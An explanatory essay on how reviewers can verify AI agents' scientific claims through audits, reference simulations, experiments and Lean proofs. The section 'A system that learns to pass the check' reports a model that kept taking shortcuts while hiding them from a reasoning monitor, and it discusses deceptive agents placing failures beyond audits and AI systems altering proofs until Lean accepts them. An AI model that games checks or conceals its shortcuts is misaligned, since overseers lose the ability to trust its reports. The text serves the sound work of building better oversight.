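A wrong *C* has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one round, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20. Twenty rounds take 0.6 percent of the work of recomputing the product. These limits hold for any wrong *C*, however the agent produced it, as long as the agent couldn't predict *r*.

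Few scientific claims have a check this good, so reviewers usually have to test the parts of an analysis separately. The National Academies committee recommends building models from modules that staff can isolate and test, for example on artificial data with a known answer. Reviewers could test an agent's analysis in the same way, by adding an effect of known size to artificial data and seeing whether the agent's code finds it. This would test the code, but not whether the real data are sufficient to answer the question.

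Reviewers also need access to the work. The committee warns that restrictions on companies' model weights, data and code often prevent rigorous checking.

### Forty reference runs and two experiments

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent designs a steel pressure vessel whose wall stress must not exceed 80 percent of the steel's yield stress. The pressure, the temperature and the load from attached pipes vary from day to day. After ten million surrogate runs, the agent reports a design whose highest predicted stress is 76 percent of the yield stress. The reviewers can do at most 40 reference runs and two experiments.

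They could use all 40 runs to test random operating conditions. If every run met the limit, they could say with 95 percent confidence that the design exceeds it under fewer than 7.2 percent of conditions, since 0.928⁴⁰ is about 0.05. That still allows up to about 26 days a year above the limit. The sample would also have to come from the conditions the chosen design will face. Most of the ten million runs were for designs the agent rejected, so a random sample of those runs would mainly test the search rather than the chosen design.

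The agent's search is a reason to start with a reference run on the chosen design. An optimiser tends to select designs whose stress the surrogate underestimates, and ten million runs give it many chances to do so. If each run had scored a different design, all the designs were equally good, and the surrogate's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the lowest prediction would be about 5 points too low on average, which is more than the design's 4-point margin. Real errors would be correlated and the designs would differ, so the bias would probably be smaller, but only a reference run on the chosen design can measure it.

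A reasonable division of the 40 runs is the following.

| Runs | Where the reviewers spend them | What they learn if every run meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The chosen design under its worst predicted conditions, and seven copies with slightly different dimensions | The predicted margin was not just a product of the search, and small manufacturing errors do not remove it |
| 8 | The corners of the operating range, at the edge of the training regime | The whole range meets the limit, provided that stress does not peak at intermediate conditions |
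| 19 | The chosen design under random operating conditions | Fewer than about 15 percent of conditions exceed the limit, with 95 percent confidence |
| 5 | Held in reserve | |

The reviewers should start with the worst predicted conditions. If the stress there is above 80 percent, they can reject the design after one run. The copies with altered dimensions matter because an optimiser often pushes a design to a limit, where a slightly thinner wall could make it fail.

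The corner runs can be the most informative because they use knowledge of the physics. With three inputs, each at its lowest or highest value, there are 2³ = 8 corners. If the stress never peaks at an intermediate value of one input while the other two stay fixed, its maximum over the whole range must be at a corner, so eight runs are enough to find it. The random runs help test this assumption, since a random run with a higher stress than every corner would refute it.

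Conformal prediction requires at least 19 random runs to give a finite 95 percent limit. With 19 runs, the limit is the largest amount by which the surrogate underestimated the stress in any of them. If that is 1.5 points, the reviewers can add 1.5 points to the surrogate's predictions for other randomly drawn conditions, but not to its prediction for the worst predicted condition, because that condition was not drawn at random.

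The best way to divide the 40 runs depends on the model's purpose. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues point out that a model for design has to be accurate only along the path the optimiser takes, but a model for risk assessment has to be accurate across many conditions. An insurer who wanted the failure rate of a thousand different vessels should therefore put most of the runs into a random sample of vessels and conditions.

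Suppose the reference simulation gives a stress of 78 percent under the worst conditions, and the same calculation on a mesh twice as coarse gives 75. For a second-order method, the remaining numerical error is about (78 − 75)/3 = 1 point, so the exact solution of the equations is near 79, which is still about 1 point below the design limit.

The two experiments have to test whether the simulation itself is right. Just counting successes is almost worthless, because two passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 percent. The engineers should instead measure strain at many points on the wall and compare it with predictions they recorded beforehand. One test could use the worst conditions from the simulation, and the other could use a vessel from a different batch at high temperature, where the formula for the steel's strength is probably least certain.

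If the measurements are uncertain by 2 points, they can't confirm a margin of 1 point, even when they match the simulation perfectly. The reviewers could ask for better instruments, but it might be easier to ask the agent for a different design. A slightly heavier vessel with a predicted stress of 65 percent would be much easier to approve on the same budget. Wherever an agent has some freedom in what it designs, people can ask for a design that is easy to check.

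If one of the 19 random runs exceeds the limit, the 95 percent bound on the failure rate rises to about 23 percent. The reserve runs may show that the problem occurs only at high temperatures, and the reviewers could then consider approving the vessel for a narrower range. But they would have chosen that range after seeing the results, and five runs are too few to test it properly. Until they have a new sample, they should treat the design as a candidate for further work. If a burst vessel could kill someone, even 40 clean runs and two good experiments should not be the only basis for approval.

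### Proofs that a computer has checked

For some mathematical claims, reviewers can have a computer check every step of the proof instead of reading the steps themselves. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer exhaustively checks a formal proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is one of the programs that do this, and its core, the kernel, applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

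On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991. Waves can focus very sharply for an instant, and the conjecture limits how sharply they can focus at a typical moment. The next day the models had a version of the proof in Lean, and OpenAI published both on 26 October with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

A formal proof can be verified completely. Anyone can rerun the check, which involves no training regime and has no failure rate. It also doesn't matter how often the system failed before it succeeded. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI release contained results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems the company had given its model. If these had been statistical findings, some might have passed by luck, but the other 3,600 or so attempts have no bearing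 on whether a formal proof is correct.

The formal statement may still not mean what people think it means. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In effect, this version requires primes *p* and *q* with (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0. But Lean's ordinary whole numbers have no negative values, so subtraction stops at zero, and 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for every even *n* from 6 upwards, although 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for all but one of 999,998 even numbers. The proof is trivial and valid, but it has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

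The proof passed all six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran, but no number of kernel checks can detect that a valid proof proves the wrong statement. Repeated checks are still useful because kernels can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a past bug in Lean.

Experts already worry about whether formal statements match the problems they are meant to express. In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement (discussion recorded in Nguyễn, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*). Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the results in OpenAI's October release had complete Lean proofs, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that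 the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena reported that nobody had yet systematically run the recommended tests of AI-written Lean code on that release.

A formal proof may also cover only some of the announced results. In December, OpenAI released a proof that a four-dimensional space can have the topology of a sphere without its usual smooth structure. Lean verified the proof for one such space, which is enough to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. However, GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accompanying papers assert that there are infinitely many. Readers need to know which of these claims was checked in Lean.

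A statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Leech and colleagues describe a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. The formal statement of its main result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. A formal statement of the local smoothing conjecture needs more definitions, because it has to specify the waves, a measure of their sharpness and an average over time.

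Mathematicians can test a formal statement much as engineers test code. They can try it on cases with known answers. In the Goldbach example, checking *n* = 20 exposes the error. They can also try to derive known consequences from it. The local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle, so a formal statement of local smoothing that was accidentally too weak would probably not imply Kakeya. Alternatively, two teams can formalise the problem separately and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent.

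*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, does not correspond to the accompanying written proof. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until it passes Lean's checks. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right, but a mathematician who reuses a step from the written proof may be relying on an error.

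They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing. A perfect automatic translator is therefore impossible, but an expert can still read nine lines and decide what they mean.

There is little direct evidence yet on how much formal proofs reduce errors in AI-written mathematics. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers from the October release because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But about 55 percent of the papers in the release had no Lean code. If the three papers shared one error, as Xena's account suggests, that error was more likely than not to occur in papers without Lean code, even if Lean made no difference.

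The evidence from older, human-written mathematics is better. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. AI translation has also changed quickly. In May 2026 a paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors, but experts accepted Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and were satisfied with Axiom's work in November.

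A formal proof can give strong grounds for believing a result that remains opaque in Humphreys's sense. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but regards doing so as essentially an appeal to authority. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a specialist's response to another of the AI proofs, complains that the crucial idea appears deep in the paper without comment and that the Lean version gives no understanding. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. The lack of explanation matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the idea elsewhere, though hardly at all to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

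For the pressure vessel, a formal proof could at best replace the reference runs. The engineers would still need their two experiments, because the real steel could contain a flaw that the equations leave out.

### A system that learns to pass the check

Checking a surrogate doesn't change how it behaves, but an AI system in training may learn to pass a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) gives an example involving shortcuts, where a model gets a good score without properly doing the task. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

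During the training run, features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in its reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

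Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and Google had to infer some of the shortcuts from features of the solutions. Still, the result matters for reviewers who rely on an agent's own account of its work.

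Developers can also tune a surrogate until it does well only on the benchmark, so in both cases people need to keep the test separate from training. Developers usually know they are tuning to the benchmark, whereas nobody at Google intended to train the model to keep quiet.

Random audits are robust to this problem. Suppose an agent has finished 10,000 claims and a reviewer then draws 300 at random. The agent can't behave better on the audited claims, because it finished them before anyone knew which ones they were. The limit of about 1 percent on the failure rate therefore holds even if the agent was trying to deceive the reviewer, provided the reviewer judges each audited claim by recomputing it rather than by reading the agent's explanation. But the limit applies only to the overall failure rate, so a deceptive agent could still put a few failures where they would do the most damage.

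The choice of check also matters because some checks are easier to cheat than others. A design can pass a reference run on a condition chosen later only if it works under that condition. Reviewers can also have a second agent look for conditions under which the design fails, and use some of their reference runs to test those. The National Academies committee similarly recommends testing models with an optimiser in the loop and measuring their worst-case performance. In Lean, the easiest way to cheat is to change the statement, so someone else should write it before the system starts work.

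### Distance between claims

The inputs to a surrogate are numbers, so an analyst can calculate how far a new input is from the training data. Scientific claims have no such numerical form, so an analyst can't calculate in the same way how far a new claim is from those an agent has been tested on. An agent may have a good record on heat flow calculations, but it is unclear how far that record extends to a claim about a new catalyst.

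Similarly worded claims may not be equally reliable, because reversing one sign can turn a true equation into a false one. Reviewers can instead group claims by subject and method and estimate a failure rate for each group, but the groups soon become small. If an agent has passed all 200 of its checks, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its overall failure rate is about 1.5 percent. If only five of those checks involved the method behind the new claim, the limit for that method is about 45 percent. The reviewer has to decide which group is relevant, because the data can't determine this.

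Distance alone wasn't enough to judge surrogates either. In the cyclone experiment with FourCastNet, a similar physical process mattered more than a similar pressure. An expert can apply the same idea to a claim by breaking it into steps and comparing each with steps that others have checked. If a calculation combines a standard equation, a familiar numerical method and one new approximation, the reviewer should spend most of their time on the approximation. This method won't catch a mistake in how the steps fit together.

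### Claims without a reference simulation

Many claims cannot be checked against a slower, more trusted computation. If an agent concludes from hospital records that a drug slows dementia, reviewers cannot use a simulation to check whether it is right. They can analyse the records with another method, look for the same pattern in another country, or run a trial.

How much a second method helps depends on whether it could make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two methods are each wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1 percent of the time. If half of each method's errors come from a flaw in the records they both use, both are wrong about 5 percent of the time, and a third analysis of the same records would hardly help.

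Good predictions may not be enough to validate a model, even when data are plentiful. The National Academies committee notes that a model can fit past data well and still be wrong about what happens when an operator intervenes, so it recommends testing models on interventions too. Similarly, patients who take a drug may be healthier for other reasons, so a model could predict their health accurately and still be wrong about the drug's effect.

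The fallback is to use the claim for a less demanding purpose. A hospital would be wrong to change its treatments based on the agent's analysis, but a research funder could reasonably use it to choose the next trial. If the agent is wrong, the trial wastes money, which is a much smaller harm than giving patients a useless drug for years.

### The time that checking takes

Thorough checking can cancel most of the speedup from AI. Suppose that people take 90 days to produce a result and another 10 to check it. If AI cuts production to one day, each checked result takes 11 days instead of 100, so the whole process is only about 9 times as fast even though production is 90 times as fast. Checking a random tenth of the results lowers the average to 2 days per result, but provides only a limit on the failure rate of the other nine tenths.

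Checking proofs is becoming faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours by November, compared with 11 days in September. Experiments don't speed up in the same way. Engineers can use heat to speed up a test of how steel ages over ten years, but they then need evidence that heat ages steel in the same way as time.

Reviewers can save time by starting with the claims that others depend on and leaving unused claims unchecked. Leech and colleagues found that a 62-page paper in OpenAI's October release depends on two other new papers in the same release. The paper is about Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions. If each of three such papers had an independent 5 percent chance of containing a serious error, there would be a 14 percent chance that at least one of them did. An agent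 that builds on its own earlier claims can create much longer chains within a day. For a chain of 20 claims with the same error rate, the chance would be 64 percent.
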